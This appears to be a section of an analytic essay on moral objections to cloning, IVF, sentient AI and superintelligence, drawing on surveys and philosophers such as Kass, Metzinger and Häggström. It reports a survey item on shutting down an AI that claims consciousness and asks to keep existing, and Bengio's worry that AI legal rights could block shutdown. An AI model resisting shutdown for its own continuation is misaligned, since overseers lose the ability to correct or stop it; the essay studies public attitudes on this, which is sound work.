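In a 2020 survey, researchers in the Netherlands asked people about editing the genes of embryos, on the assumption that it was safe and effective. They found that 69% approved of it to prevent a severe muscle disease, but only 9% approved of it to increase intelligence. Most people evidently had no absolute objection to altering an embryo, but they did not accept every use even if it was safe. Opinion on safe cloning might also depend on its purpose, with more sympathy for an infertile couple than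 for someone who wants to clone a basketball star.

Gallup's figures may also make opposition look firmer than it is, because respondents had to choose between "acceptable" and "wrong". In *Emotional Reactions to Human Reproductive Cloning*, May (2016) explained cloning to 226 Americans recruited online and asked them to rate its morality on a seven-point scale. 47% leaned towards calling it immoral, 37% leaned the other way and 16% chose the midpoint. May suggests that the explanation dispelled myths, such as the idea that clones would be mindless drones bred for their organs. Gallup found that 80% or more called cloning wrong, but the gap probably has several causes, since online workers aren't typical Americans.

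### Kass's argument from repugnance

Kass first published his essay in 1997, a few months after the news about Dolly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human cloning repels nearly everyone, believers and atheists alike.
2. In crucial cases, repugnance expresses a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words.
3. Cloning is one of these cases, because people are reacting to a violation of things they rightly hold dear, and not merely to something strange or new.
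4. Widespread repugnance is therefore evidence that cloning is wrong, and anyone who dismisses it as timidity or superstition has to show why.

Kass admits that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. For the second premise he relies on examples, including incest between consenting adults, sex with animals and eating human flesh. He doubts that anyone can give an adequate argument for the horror people feel at these things, but he doesn't think this makes the horror suspect. Most people who hear Haidt's story about the brother and sister end up unable to say what was wrong, but Kass would say they were still right to think it was wrong.

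He also thinks people can put part of this wisdom into words, and he raises three objections. Cloned children would have trouble forming their own identity, because people would always compare them with the original. Having children would become more like manufacturing them. And parents who chose a child's entire genetic make-up would exercise a kind of despotism, even if they meant well. The first objection is largely a prediction about harm. The other two are about what it means to have a child, so they would still apply if a clone grew up healthy and happy.

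The first premise is a factual claim, and May's survey counts against it. Before seeing any list of emotions, only 11.5% of participants described their reaction in words such as "disgust" or "creepy". When given a list, 31% chose disgust or repugnance, 45% chose anxiety and 68% chose interest or curiosity. Among those who thought cloning immoral, 59% picked disgust from the list, but only 24% had mentioned it unprompted. Research on GM food found a similar drop in reported disgust when people could answer in their own words.

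Kass could reply that by repugnance he means moral horror, not nausea, and most Americans may well feel that horror about cloning. But May points out that the argument becomes circular if "repugnant" just means "wrong". Kass could instead argue that cloning probably is wrong because it seems wrong to most people. That is a reasonable place to start, but it gives repugnance no special authority, and someone would still have to find out why cloning seems wrong to them.

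Critics of the second premise say that repugnance has a bad record. May cites Martha Nussbaum, who argues that it is morally unreliable, and Gregory Pence, who thinks we should regard it with suspicion unless we find some reason to trust it. The Finnish scholar Jussi Niemelä, whose article BioEdge (2025) summarises, explains disgust at cloning, in vitro fertilisation and homosexuality as a reaction to things that violate our instinctive picture of how biology works. Homosexuality is the most damaging example for the second premise, because repugnance at gay couples was once very widespread, felt as immediate as repugnance at incest, and helped to imprison people who had harmed nobody.

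Kass's examples support his argument less than they seem to. He includes rape and murder, but we have excellent arguments against both, so they can't show that repugnance helps us recognize wrongs we couldn't identify by argument. Incest and cannibalism are better examples. But even if repugnance is a reliable guide in those cases, we also need to know how often people feel it toward something innocent, and Kass mentions such cases only in passing.

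Repugnance may still be evidence that something is wrong, since people often notice a problem before they can explain it. A native speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule, and a nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before the instruments show it. We can trust these intuitions because we can check them afterwards, against other speakers' judgments or the patient's later condition. Repugnance at cloning might be just as accurate, but Kass gives us no comparable way to check it.

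Kass tries to show that the reaction isn't simply a preference for what is natural. A friend asked him whether he would have to defend asexual reproduction if humans had always reproduced that way and somebody had just invented sex. He answers that creatures like us could never have existed without sex, since only sexual animals seek out others for a purpose that outlasts them. This avoids the question of whether people in such a world would feel the same horror at sex that he feels at cloning. If they would, the horror depends on what people are used to.

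The fourth premise is the easiest to defend because it claims only a presumption. If most people recoil from something, it's sensible to examine it more carefully before allowing it. But a presumption can be rebutted, and Kass wanted cloning banned. In 1997 the medical risk was enough to justify a ban on its own.

### In vitro fertilisation as a test

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and placing the embryo in the womb. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo recalls in Nautilus that critics denounced the first IVF birth, in 1978, as playing God with human reproduction. More than 8 million babies have been born through IVF since then, and Gallup reports that Americans now widely regard it as morally acceptable. We can't infer from these denunciations how many ordinary people agreed in 1978, since people who condemn a technology in public are not a representative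 sample.

The history of IVF seems at first to favour Kass's critics, because if the people who were horrified by it had detected a real wrong, someone should be able to say by now what it was. Kass, who had argued against what he called "babies without sex" since the early 1970s, disagrees. He thinks it is dehumanising to separate procreation from sex, love and intimacy, "no matter how good the product". He believes the general acceptance of IVF helped make people readier to accept cloning, and quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov on how people get used to everything.

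Kass is right that getting used to a practice doesn't make it right. People have got used to terrible things, including slavery. But if lasting repugnance is a sign of wisdom and fading repugnance is a sign of numbness, nothing that happens after the birth of a healthy child could count against him. One of his predictions was easier to test. In 1972 he warned that the new ways of making babies would undermine the support that biological parenthood gives to monogamous marriage. By 1998 he thought marriage had weakened, but he put much of the blame on the sexual revolution, divorce and wider cultural change. On his own account, it's hard to tell whether IVF did any of the damage.

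Familiarity doesn't always bring acceptance. In 2001, 31% of Americans found animal cloning morally acceptable, and in 2026, thirty years after Dolly's birth, the share was a record low of 27%. One difference is that many people know a child conceived by IVF, or a couple who badly wanted one, while hardly anyone has seen a cloned cow or has a reason to value one. The animals' poor health probably also counted against cloning. So people may have accepted IVF because it turned out to be safe and useful, and not merely because they got used to it. If so, much of the early opposition to IVF was like Ruth's, even when people expressed it as horror.

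Human cloning hasn't had the same chance, because no cloned child has shown people whether their fears were justified. Some objections to IVF have also persisted. Gallup finds that 49% of Americans consider it acceptable to destroy frozen embryos left over from IVF, while 43% consider it wrong. Those who consider it wrong may also feel repugnance, but they can say that they think the embryo is being wronged, and the birth of millions of healthy babies doesn't address that objection.

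## Unease at building minds

People who object to destroying frozen embryos think that the embryo is a victim. Sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as pleasure or suffering, also raises the question of whether there is a victim. Suppose a company announces a robot carer for old people and says that the robot has real feelings, so its kindness is not an act. People might object that the robot could suffer, or that making a mind to be a servant wrongs it, even if it is content. They might feel that humans lose something special if machines can feel sympathy, or they might just find the robot eerie.

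The worry about suffering is usually consequentialist, because it would go away if the company could show that the robot was content. It differs from Ruth's fear of superintelligence mainly in who gets hurt. The objection to servitude is non-consequentialist, since it applies even to a contented robot. Someone who wants humans to stay special may be predicting that people will feel useless, which is a claim about consequences, or may think, like Daniel, that this is a line humans shouldn't cross. Eeriness is a feeling, not yet a reason to object, and people can take it as a warning of danger or as a sign that the robot is wrong in itself.

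### Metzinger's case for a moratorium

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants governments to act on the possibility of suffering before anyone knows whether it is real. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks creating them. The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons.
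2. Machines may become conscious, and some of them may suffer.
3. There could be far more of them than there are humans, so the increase could be enormous and irreversible.
4. We have no good theory of consciousness or suffering, so nobody can calculate this risk.
5. It is unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size.

Metzinger also assumes that any being that can suffer counts morally, whatever it is made of, and that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness.

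The first premise depends heavily on that last assumption. Having a child almost certainly adds some suffering to the world, and most people think the child's happiness justifies it. A company could make the same argument for building a robot carer that enjoyed most of its life. Metzinger can reply that suffering counts for more than happiness, but someone who weighs them equally would want to know whether conscious machines are likely to be miserable, and nobody knows that.

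Critics have mostly attacked the idea that machines could be conscious. According to the newsletter *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness belongs to living things and not to computation, which would make conscious AI unlikely. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) accuses Metzinger of a category error, the mistake of treating one kind of thing as another. Metzinger says only that conscious machines might bring about an explosion of suffering, and that this suffering could be quite unlike ours, but the paper describes him as arguing that they would bring about an explosion of human-like suffering.

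The second premise requires only that conscious machines be possible, so to reject it a critic would have to be nearly certain that they are impossible. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers about AI that can perceive and feel. The median researcher put the chance that such a system already existed at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. These researchers are not experts on consciousness, and only 6% of those who received an invitation took part. Still, many of them think such systems are more likely than not to exist this century, which makes the risk hard to dismiss as a confusion.

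The step from the fourth premise to the fifth is weaker. If nobody can calculate the risk, nobody can show that it outweighs the harm a ban would do, which depends on what the ban covers. Stopping the few projects that openly try to build conscious machines would do little harm, but Metzinger also wants to ban research that "knowingly risks" creating them. Without a theory of consciousness, nobody can say which AI systems are free of that risk. A strict regulator could therefore stop a large part of AI research, while a lenient one would let any company continue as long as it avoided investigating whether its systems might be conscious.

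There might be a way to build conscious machines that can't suffer. Metzinger lists four conditions that he thinks any suffering requires:

- The system is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
- It has states that it wants to end.
- It can't step back from those states, because it experiences them as simply real and not as something its own mind is representing.

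If the list is right, engineers could prevent suffering by reliably blocking any one of the conditions on it. But pain helps animals avoid damage and learn quickly. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) doubts that a machine could keep these benefits without the suffering. Metzinger fears that companies might have a commercial motive to let machines suffer if machines that can't switch off their distress learn faster. He also admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering may be the first to produce it.

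Metzinger's objection is consequentialist despite his talk of red lines. He would let governments repeal the ban before 2050 if research showed which kinds of machine experience were harmless, or extend it if research didn't. A person could also oppose machine suffering on the grounds that a company may not torment one robot, just as it may not torment one human being, even if doing so led to a cure for a million patients.

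### Servants and rivals

Suppose the company builds a robot carer that never suffers, enjoys looking after people more than anything else, and never wishes for another life. A forum post, *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience*, complains that anyone could own such beings and make them do whatever they wanted. The post connects this with suffering, but some people would object to the ownership even if the robot never suffered. They might compare the robot to a slave raised to love serving, who is still wronged because the owner instilled that love.

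One reply is that the slave could have had a different life, but the robot would never have existed if nobody had wanted a carer. Kass rejected the same reply when philosophers used it to defend cloning, but his example was a child infected with HIV, and this robot isn't ill or unhappy. His complaint about despotic parents applies better to the robot, because a company that chooses what a mind will want has even more control than parents who choose a child's genes.

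But this argument may rule out too much. Every artificial mind has to start with some desires, and its makers will have chosen them, or at least the process that produced them. If that alone is despotism, it would be wrong to build any conscious machine, even one that is then set free, and the objection would no longer depend on servitude.

Few people seem to object to AI servitude itself. Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, found in 2023 that 71% of Americans thought sentient AI deserved respectful treatment, but 85% thought AI should remain subservient to humans. When Dreksler and colleagues asked 825 US adults what an AI with feelings should have, autonomy and civil and political rights were among the least popular answers. Most people wanted it to behave honestly and be accountable. People can hold these views and still oppose building sentient AI, because they may want humans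 to control it if somebody builds it anyway.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people want to keep humans and machines apart. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 71% of Americans supported a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, 72% supported one on robot-human hybrids, and 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers. Simons's idea that societies need a line between persons and things fits opposition to giving humans artificial parts better than concern about machines suffering does. But people may also have feared that only the rich would get the enhancements, or that enhanced people would dominate everyone else.

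An argument that seems to defend human status can be about safety. In early 2026 several public figures argued against giving AI systems legal personhood, which would let the systems hold rights in their own name. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* reports a warning from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that such rights might prevent humans from shutting down dangerous systems. His objection would not apply to harmless systems, but someone who thought that only humans can be persons would still object to giving them personhood.

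### Eeriness and machines that seem to feel

Robots that look almost human often make people uneasy, an effect roboticists call the uncanny valley. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner suggested in *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012) that the unease comes from seeing signs of feeling in something that shouldn't have any. They distinguished experience, the capacity to feel things such as fear and pain, from agency, the capacity to plan and act.

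Gray and Wegner showed participants a video of a robot's head, filmed either from the front, where they could see its human-like face, or from behind, where they saw wiring. Those who saw the face felt more unease and were more inclined to think that the robot could feel, which partly explained their unease. Because a face differs from wiring in many ways, the next experiment described a computer in words instead. Participants found a computer that could feel more unnerving than one that could plan and act, or one that was just very powerful. In a third experiment, they found a man described as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear more unnerving than one described as unable to plan. People seem to expect feelings in humans but not in machines, and are disturbed when either expectation is wrong.

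Later research supports part of this account. Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the Uncanny Valley of Mind*, used virtual reality to show people an emotional conversation between two digital characters. Everyone saw the same scene, but those who believed the characters were autonomous AI found it eerier. MacDorman (2024), in *Does Mind Perception Explain the Uncanny Valley?*, reviewed earlier experiments, ran a new one, and concluded that almost-human robots are eerie mainly because of how they look. Both findings could be right, because a description of a feeling machine may unsettle people for a different reason than a rubbery face does.

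None of these experiments shows that eeriness leads people to want a ban. Nor can one infer from the feeling what kind of objection someone has. Royzman and colleagues' students took "creeped out" to mean nervous about a threat. If a machine that can feel creeps people out in that sense, assuring them that it is harmless might calm them. Kass would probably treat the same reaction as a sign that the machine is wrong in itself, though he could not check this, just as he could not with cloning.

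### Support for a ban on sentient AI

In its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, Sentience Institute has asked Americans since 2021 whether they support a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AI. Dreksler and colleagues asked a similar question about a government ban on AI with subjective experience.

| Survey | Participants | Support for a ban |
|---|---|---|
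| AIMS, 2021 | Nationally representative | 58% |
| AIMS, 2023, main survey | Nationally representative | 62% |
| AIMS, 2023, supplement | Nationally representative | 69% |
| AIMS, late 2024 | Nationally representative | 66% |
| AIMS, late 2024 | Recruited on Prolific | 57% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | Recruited on Prolific | 31% |

The AIMS figures leave out people who had no opinion. According to *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022), they made up 17% of respondents in 2021, so about 48% of the whole sample supported a ban. That was still twice the median guess of 24% from people on the forecasting site Metaculus, whom the institute had invited to predict the 2021 result. Many respondents also had no settled idea of what they would be banning, since 42% were unsure whether AI could ever be sentient and 24%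 thought it could not.

Support probably rose after 2021, but the two surveys from 2023 differ by seven points, so small changes between years don't mean much. The 2023 supplement also asked about human extinction and about slowing AI down, which may have made people more cautious.

The low figure from Dreksler and colleagues is harder to explain. They recruited the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found that Prolific users were less likely to support a ban than a nationally representative sample (57% against 66%). That accounts for only part of the difference. "Sentience in robots" may remind people of films in which robots rebel, while Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience with ordinary examples such as seeing, hearing and feeling pleasure. The answer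 options and the treatment of people without an opinion probably mattered too.

More of the public in that survey opposed a government ban (41%) than supported one. But 41% agreed that developers should *never choose* to build AI with subjective experience, while 31% disagreed. Some people apparently think developers shouldn't build it but don't want the government to forbid it. The AI researchers were much more permissive. Only 17% thought developers should never build such systems, and 66% opposed a government ban.

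People can support the same ban for different reasons. Metzinger could support it because the machine might suffer, Ruth because it might attack us, and Daniel because he thinks making minds is not our business. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether concern for humans, concern for AI systems or a broader moral attitude explains the support for restrictions. Pollsters could learn more by asking people whether they would still support a ban if the machine would be both happy and harmless.

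Other answers suggest that many people object out of fear for humans. In the 2023 supplement, 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, only slightly fewer than supported a ban on sentient AI, so sentience seems to add little to the opposition to powerful AI. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed.

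In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 supplement to measure how worry about harm from AI relates to support for bans. They averaged people's support for three bans: on sentient AI, on AI smarter than humans, and on data centres large enough to train it. After adjustment for demographics and trust, someone who was one standard deviation more worried was 0.59 standard deviations more in favour of the bans, a stronger link than they found for trust in government, companies or AI itself.

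But the study's four questions about risk all concerned harm to people, so it couldn't have detected concern for the machines. Combining the three bans also hides anything distinctive about sentience. And some respondents may have rated AI as dangerous because they already thought it was wrong, as Liu and Ditto would expect.

### Shutting down a machine that asks to live

If people wanted a ban for the machine's sake, we might expect them to object to destroying a machine that seems conscious. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about this as part of a larger study of which uses of AI people find acceptable. The study included 20 ways of treating AI systems. Each participant rated a random selection of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so about 70 people rated each treatment.

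| Treatment of an AI system | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant | 6.01 |
| Shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing | 5.24 |
| Deleting an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 |
| Treating an AI with human-like intelligence as property to buy, sell or discard | 3.65 |
| Being consistently rude to a voice assistant | 2.82 |
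| Forcing a personal AI to do tasks it was programmed to refuse | 2.64 |
| Forcing an AI beyond its safety limits, possibly damaging it | 1.61 |

Participants on average found it acceptable to shut down a machine that asked to live, but considerably less acceptable to be rude to Siri. Eriksson and colleagues call this a paradox, in which the public offers AI courtesy but doesn't recognise its right to exist. The result looks less strange if participants were judging the human's behaviour. Thanking a machine takes little effort and keeps up a good habit, and someone who insults a voice assistant all day may seem unpleasant even if the assistant feels nothing.

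The rating for the shutdown suggests that a machine's plea doesn't move people much, but they may not have believed it. The description said the AI *claimed* to be conscious, and a chatbot can produce that sentence whether or not it is true. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the median member of the public put the chance that any AI already had subjective experience at 5%, but wanted to be 67% confident before giving an AI moral consideration. Someone with those views could shut down the machine without guilt and still be horrified at hurting one that really felt pain.

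A person could believe the machine and still accept the shutdown. Metzinger's argument is about suffering, and a machine switched off painlessly doesn't suffer. He thinks the human craving to go on existing is a product of evolution that rational machines need not share. He could therefore approve of the shutdown and still want a ban on building the machine. None of the 20 treatments involved deliberately causing pain to an AI that participants knew could feel it, which would have been a better test of his kind of concern.

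The harshest ratings aren't clear evidence of concern for the machine either. When participants judged forcing an AI beyond its safety limits, 93% ticked "risky", and many were probably thinking of the people it might injure. The ratings for treating a human-like AI as property are better evidence, because doing so involves no obvious danger to anyone else. Participants found it slightly unacceptable, although about half said it would benefit someone. Some may have shared the objection to servitude.

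Concern for machines is probably a weaker motive for resisting AI than fear for humans. Dreksler and colleagues found that people were divided on whether to protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience for its own sake. Support for protecting such AI was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

Eriksson and colleagues also recruited participants on Prolific. In Pauketat and colleagues' comparison, Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI than the national sample did, so the wider public might be less comfortable with the shutdown than a rating of 5.24 suggests. But Prolific users also saw less risk from AI, so their lower support for a ban could come from caring less about AI, fearing it less, or both.

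## Risk imposed without consent

People who fear AI may also resent whoever is putting them in danger. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver has at least asked. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake.

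If the driver jumped without asking and landed safely, the passengers would still have a complaint. The offence would be risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Häggström's historical example is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead. We now know the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know it then. If they wronged the rest of humanity, they did so by acting despite a doubt they had not shared with anyone else.

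### An objection that grows with the danger

Leila, unlike Ruth, thinks superintelligence is a good bet. She puts the chance that it kills everyone at 5%, and she thinks the cures and wealth it would otherwise bring outweigh that risk. She still wants the companies to stop, because they are betting her life without her consent. Her objection is non-consequentialist, since she holds it despite thinking the gamble is worth taking.

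Daniel, who thinks humans have no business making minds greater than their own, would object just as much if there were no danger. Leila's objection depends on the size of the risk. She would object far more strongly to a 50% chance of catastrophe than she does to a 5% chance, and she would have nothing to complain about if the chance were 10⁻³⁰. Häggström suspects that anyone who crosses a street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War.

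This makes Leila hard to tell apart from Ruth in a survey, because either woman would be satisfied if she believed an assurance of safety. To distinguish them, a pollster would have to keep the danger constant and vary who had agreed to it. If a fair vote of the whole world approved the risk, Ruth would be as frightened as before, but Leila would have much less to object to.

Some objections about consent don't depend on the chance of death. Häggström expects that even a successful superintelligence would "wreak havoc" on the labour market and transform every part of society, and he thinks it unjust to do that to people without asking them. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion article, makes both complaints and calls the companies' behaviour tyranny. It also cites a 2016 interview in which Altman said OpenAI planned to let much of the world elect representatives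 to a governance board, explaining that an outsider would naturally ask why these people got to decide what happened to him. According to the article, OpenAI never set up such a board.

A consequentialist can also care about consent. Companies that keep the profits of a gamble and spread the danger over everyone else will probably gamble too much, and having to ask permission would restrain them. But someone who valued consent only for this reason would stop requiring it if the companies turned out to be good judges of risk.

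### Hansson's dilemma

In medicine, informed consent means a doctor explains an operation and its dangers, and the patient is free to refuse. This works because a refusal affects hardly anyone but the patient. Häggström describes a dilemma, due to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in applying this idea to large engineering projects. If everyone affected can veto a project, almost no large project will go ahead. Even if only one person in a billion objected to superintelligence, that would be eight vetoes. But Hansson thinks that if individuals have no veto, we shouldn't call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

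We could give people a veto only over serious risks. Bridges and airports impose tiny risks on most people, so they could go ahead, but superintelligence might be blocked. This would be better than a veto over every risk, but one stubborn person could still stop a project that everyone else wanted, even one that would save far more lives than it endangered.

Häggström accepts that informed consent in the medical sense doesn't suit projects that affect a whole society. Leila therefore has to say what would count as asking her, though this doesn't mean the companies may do as they like.

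### Substitutes for consent

Häggström's own answer is democratic consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 Häggström thought neither condition held. AI has since become a bigger issue in American elections. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that voters' objections to nearby data centres had come to dominate the 2026 campaign season. But a person can vote against a data centre because of the noise, so we can't infer from that vote whether they would accept the risk of building superintelligence.

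An election would settle who has the authority to decide, but it wouldn't mean that Leila had consented if she voted against the winners. People often put up with this, as when their government sets a speed limit they consider dangerous. But they can campaign to change a speed limit, whereas nobody will be able to reverse a decision that leads to extinction. An American election would also leave out about 96% of the people at risk.

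Another substitute is hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if someone asked. A surgeon can reasonably rely on it when operating on an unconscious patient, because the patient can't answer and almost everyone wants to live. But AI companies could ask people, and it isn't obvious what they would say. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI their "Faust parameter". Häggström reports that Aaronson's is 2%, and gives no personal figure but would accept far less than the current risk, which Häggström thinks is at least 10%.

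Companies can't assume that the public would want the results the companies hope for. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's ideas of an AI utopia, and that respondents did not find them desirable. If that is right, better information about the benefits might not persuade people to accept the risk.

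A company might also try to make up for the lack of consent by paying people. The philosopher Robert Nozick's standard is that full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. Paying to repair a neighbour's damaged fence can meet that standard, but no payment can meet it for a death, and human extinction would leave no one to make or receive a payment.

Even full compensation doesn't always make it acceptable to impose a risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines someone who loads five of a revolver's six chambers, aims at a stranger's legs and pulls the trigger once, intending to pay in full for any wound. This is plainly wrong, however much the shooter pays. People have reason to reject being treated like that, apart from any injury.

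Companies could instead pay in advance, by giving everyone a share of the profits from AI. This would answer people who complain that they share the risks but not the upside. It would satisfy Leila only if she could avoid the risk by turning the money down. She can't, so even if the companies paid her, they would be imposing the risk without her consent.

### Two contractualist tests

Under contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is permissible if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could *reasonably* reject, even if nobody has actually agreed to it. Each person's objection is considered separately, not added to other people's. In Endörfer's example, killing a man called Bob would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him is wrong because his objection to dying is much stronger than any one person's objection to being uncomfortable.

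Contractualists disagree about how to treat harm that is only possible. *Ex ante* contractualists look at people's prospects before anything happens, so they discount a harm by how unlikely it is. *Ex post* contractualists look at how people can be expected to end up, so if someone will almost certainly be harmed, they count that harm in full, even though they can't yet say who will suffer it.

Endörfer compares the two views using air travel. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling debris. If the risks are independent, about ten of them will be injured, and the chance that nobody is injured is roughly 1 in 22,000. An ex ante contractualist permits flying, because a one-in-a-million risk is a smaller burden than giving up air travel. An ex post contractualist compares the loss of an arm with the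 loss of air travel and forbids flying unless the injured receive enough compensation.

Endörfer prefers the ex post view because of how it handles compensation. Suppose Jeb, an Amish farmer, has a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm, and $500,000 would fully compensate him for the loss. Someone who looked only at his prospects before the accident could pay him the expected value of that compensation, 50 cents, in advance and owe him nothing afterward. Endörfer finds this callous. Someone who looks at Jeb after the accident can see why he should receive the $500,000.

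We can apply both tests to AI. If AI exposes each of 8 billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. The risks might be independent, as they would be if AI systems sometimes gave fatal medical advice to one person at a time. In that case, about 8,000 people would probably die. Or everyone might share a single risk, such as a one-in-a-million chance that a superintelligence kills us all. The expected number of deaths would still be 8,000, but probably no one would die.

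| | Independent risks | One shared gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| What will probably happen | Between about 7,700 and 8,300 people die | Nobody dies |
| Chance that anyone dies | Almost 100% | 1 in a million |
| Ex ante view | Permissible if going without AI would burden someone more than this small risk does | The same |
| Ex post view | Wrong, unless a ban would cost more lives or do comparable harm to more people | No automatic veto, because nobody's death is foreseeable |

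Endörfer doesn't discuss AI, but says the ex post veto applies only when somebody is almost certain to be harmed. When harm is less likely, ex post contractualists may discount it too. They would therefore find 8,000 scattered deaths harder to justify than a small chance of extinction.

Some people will accept this result, because in the shared gamble nobody dies so that others can benefit. Others will reply that extinction also prevents future generations from existing. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of 10¹⁶ future people. With that many people, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives instead of 8,000. But Häggström considers this an impractical detour, since people alive today already have enough reason to object. He is also wary of treating the figure of 8,000 as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how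 to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

If the risk were one in a million, Leila would have little to complain about on either view. But she estimates it at 5%, and an ex ante contractualist would need a very serious reason to permit imposing a 5% chance of death on each person. The ex post veto still doesn't apply, because 5% is far from certain. So the ex ante view better explains why her objection to a single shared gamble grows with the risk, even if Endörfer is right about Jeb.

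Neither calculation fully captures Leila's complaint that nobody asked. Contractualists can account for it, because they let people reject conduct that threatens their autonomy, whatever the size of the risk. That is also why the man with the revolver can't buy permission. But almost every driver imposes some risk on people who haven't agreed to it, so Leila would have to explain why an AI company threatens her autonomy and a careful driver doesn't. Her explanation probably depends partly on the size of the risk.

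### One gamble after another

Häggström points out that if a 2% chance of extinction were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new model from other companies. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. After 35 releases it is about 0.49, which makes extinction slightly more likely than survival.

Regulators would have to limit the risk from each release to about 0.06%, or roughly 1 in 1,700, to keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%. Aaronson's 2% was a limit for AI development as a whole, so it would not justify a 2% risk at every release.

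The calculation may exaggerate the danger, because the risks are probably not independent. If the main question is whether AI systems of a certain kind turn against people at all, each harmless release is some evidence that the next will be harmless too. The evidence is weaker when each model is much more capable than the last, since a model may be safe only because it is too weak to do much damage.

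Repetition also changes the ex post verdict. Contractualists judge principles, and a principle that lets companies release any model with an extinction risk below 2% applies to every such release. After 230 independent releases, each with a risk just under 2%, the chance of extinction would be about 99%. Deaths would then be foreseeable, so an ex post contractualist would reject the principle even though no single release was likely to kill anyone.

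### The people who can't wait

A ban on superintelligence would also impose a risk on people who have not consented to it, such as a woman dying of a cancer that superintelligence might cure. Aaronson similarly argues that all of humanity faces other threats of extinction, and that AI might save us from them.

If everyone could veto both building superintelligence and banning it, no policy would be permissible. Leila therefore has to treat the two differently. She can say that the companies would endanger her, whereas people who support a ban would only fail to rescue the woman with cancer. Many people think this distinction matters, but few think it always outweighs everything else. Endörfer discusses ambulances, which may run red lights in an emergency although this puts other people at risk. We would change this rule if it killed more people than it saved, and we wouldn't let a driver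 run a red light to deliver medicine for a cold.

Contractualists may even have to side with the patient. If she will certainly die without superintelligence and would very probably live with it, her burden is greater than a 5% risk of death, and the number of people who share that risk makes no difference. This argument is a problem for Leila, but it assumes that superintelligence would arrive in time and produce the cure, and that there is no safer way to help.

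Endörfer quotes a condition proposed by the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, that people can reasonably reject a risky practice if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. Many opponents of superintelligence make a similar argument about medicine. In the press release for the statement against superintelligence, several signatories ask for AI tools that cure diseases instead of machines that nobody can control. If such tools could cure the woman's cancer, she would not need anyone to risk building superintelligence, but her claim is much stronger if only superintelligence could cure it.

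About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion people. Even if superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A delay that made superintelligence no safer would save nobody, so people who want to wait need to explain how they would use the time.

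The reply also leaves open who should decide. The law lets ambulance drivers run red lights, but not people who are late for work. If the sick have the stronger claim, the public has a reason to accept the gamble, but that doesn't entitle a company to take it on everyone's behalf. Companies sometimes add that a rival would build superintelligence if they didn't. Häggström thinks this partly explains their behaviour but doesn't excuse it. It is a better argument for rules that bind all the companies.

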